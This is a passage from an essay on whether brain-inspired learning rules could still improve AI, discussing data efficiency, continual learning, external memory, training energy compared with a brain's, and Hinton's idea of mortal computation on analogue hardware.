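The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The rule is very crude because it uses only the age of the last advance. But it is enough to show that needing a new idea does not necessarily mean AI is far off.

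### What a discovery could still improve

The brain has inspired useful engineering before. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says that an early DeepMind system partly echoed hippocampal memory replay and dopamine-based learning, but that the transformer owes little to the brain. No learning rule taken from the brain has yet beaten backpropagation in a large network, so the gains discussed here are still hypothetical.

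The most valuable gain would be learning from less data, for example in robotics, where practice is slow and expensive. It isn't clear that a new rule would provide this. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* (2024) speculates that brains learn well from little data because they are enormous relative to the amount they receive and learn in large, noisy steps. Engineers could try the same combination with backpropagation, though the essay's author rates the idea "unlikely".

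Continual learning, which means adding knowledge throughout life without losing old knowledge, is a more obvious gap, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. In the comments on *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices, and each forward pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to work everything out from the beginning. Byrnes therefore predicts that the model could not go beyond the books. A person could after some weeks, because their synapses would have changed.

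The main reply is that a model can write down what it has understood in a form that its early layers can use on the next pass, so each step builds on the last. Byrnes answers that such notes are no different from more pages of a textbook. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for puzzle games, which shows that notes can carry new ideas forward, though those games are much shallower than linear algebra.

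Engineers may not need to settle this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers it plausible that external memory, long prompts and good retrieval will be enough in practice. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI described another approach, a network that turns a document directly into changes to a language model's weights. The brain's solution may also not be a single rule. According to one long-standing theory, the hippocampus stores events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Engineers could copy that arrangement while keeping backpropagation.

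The potential saving in energy is large. Meta reported 30.84 million processor-hours for training the largest Llama 3.1 on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21,600 megawatt-hours at full power. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, about 4,000 times less. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since one training run can serve millions of people.

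A new learning rule would save little power on today's chips, but it could save much more on analogue devices like those described earlier, no two of which behave quite alike. Backpropagation needs an accurate model of the forward pass, which is hard to get for such hardware, while a local rule could adapt to each device's quirks. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because the learned weights work only in the device that learned them and are lost when it breaks. These devices could run on very little power, but they couldn't pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes, as digital networks can. That ability is one reason Hinton came to think digital networks might surpass brains.
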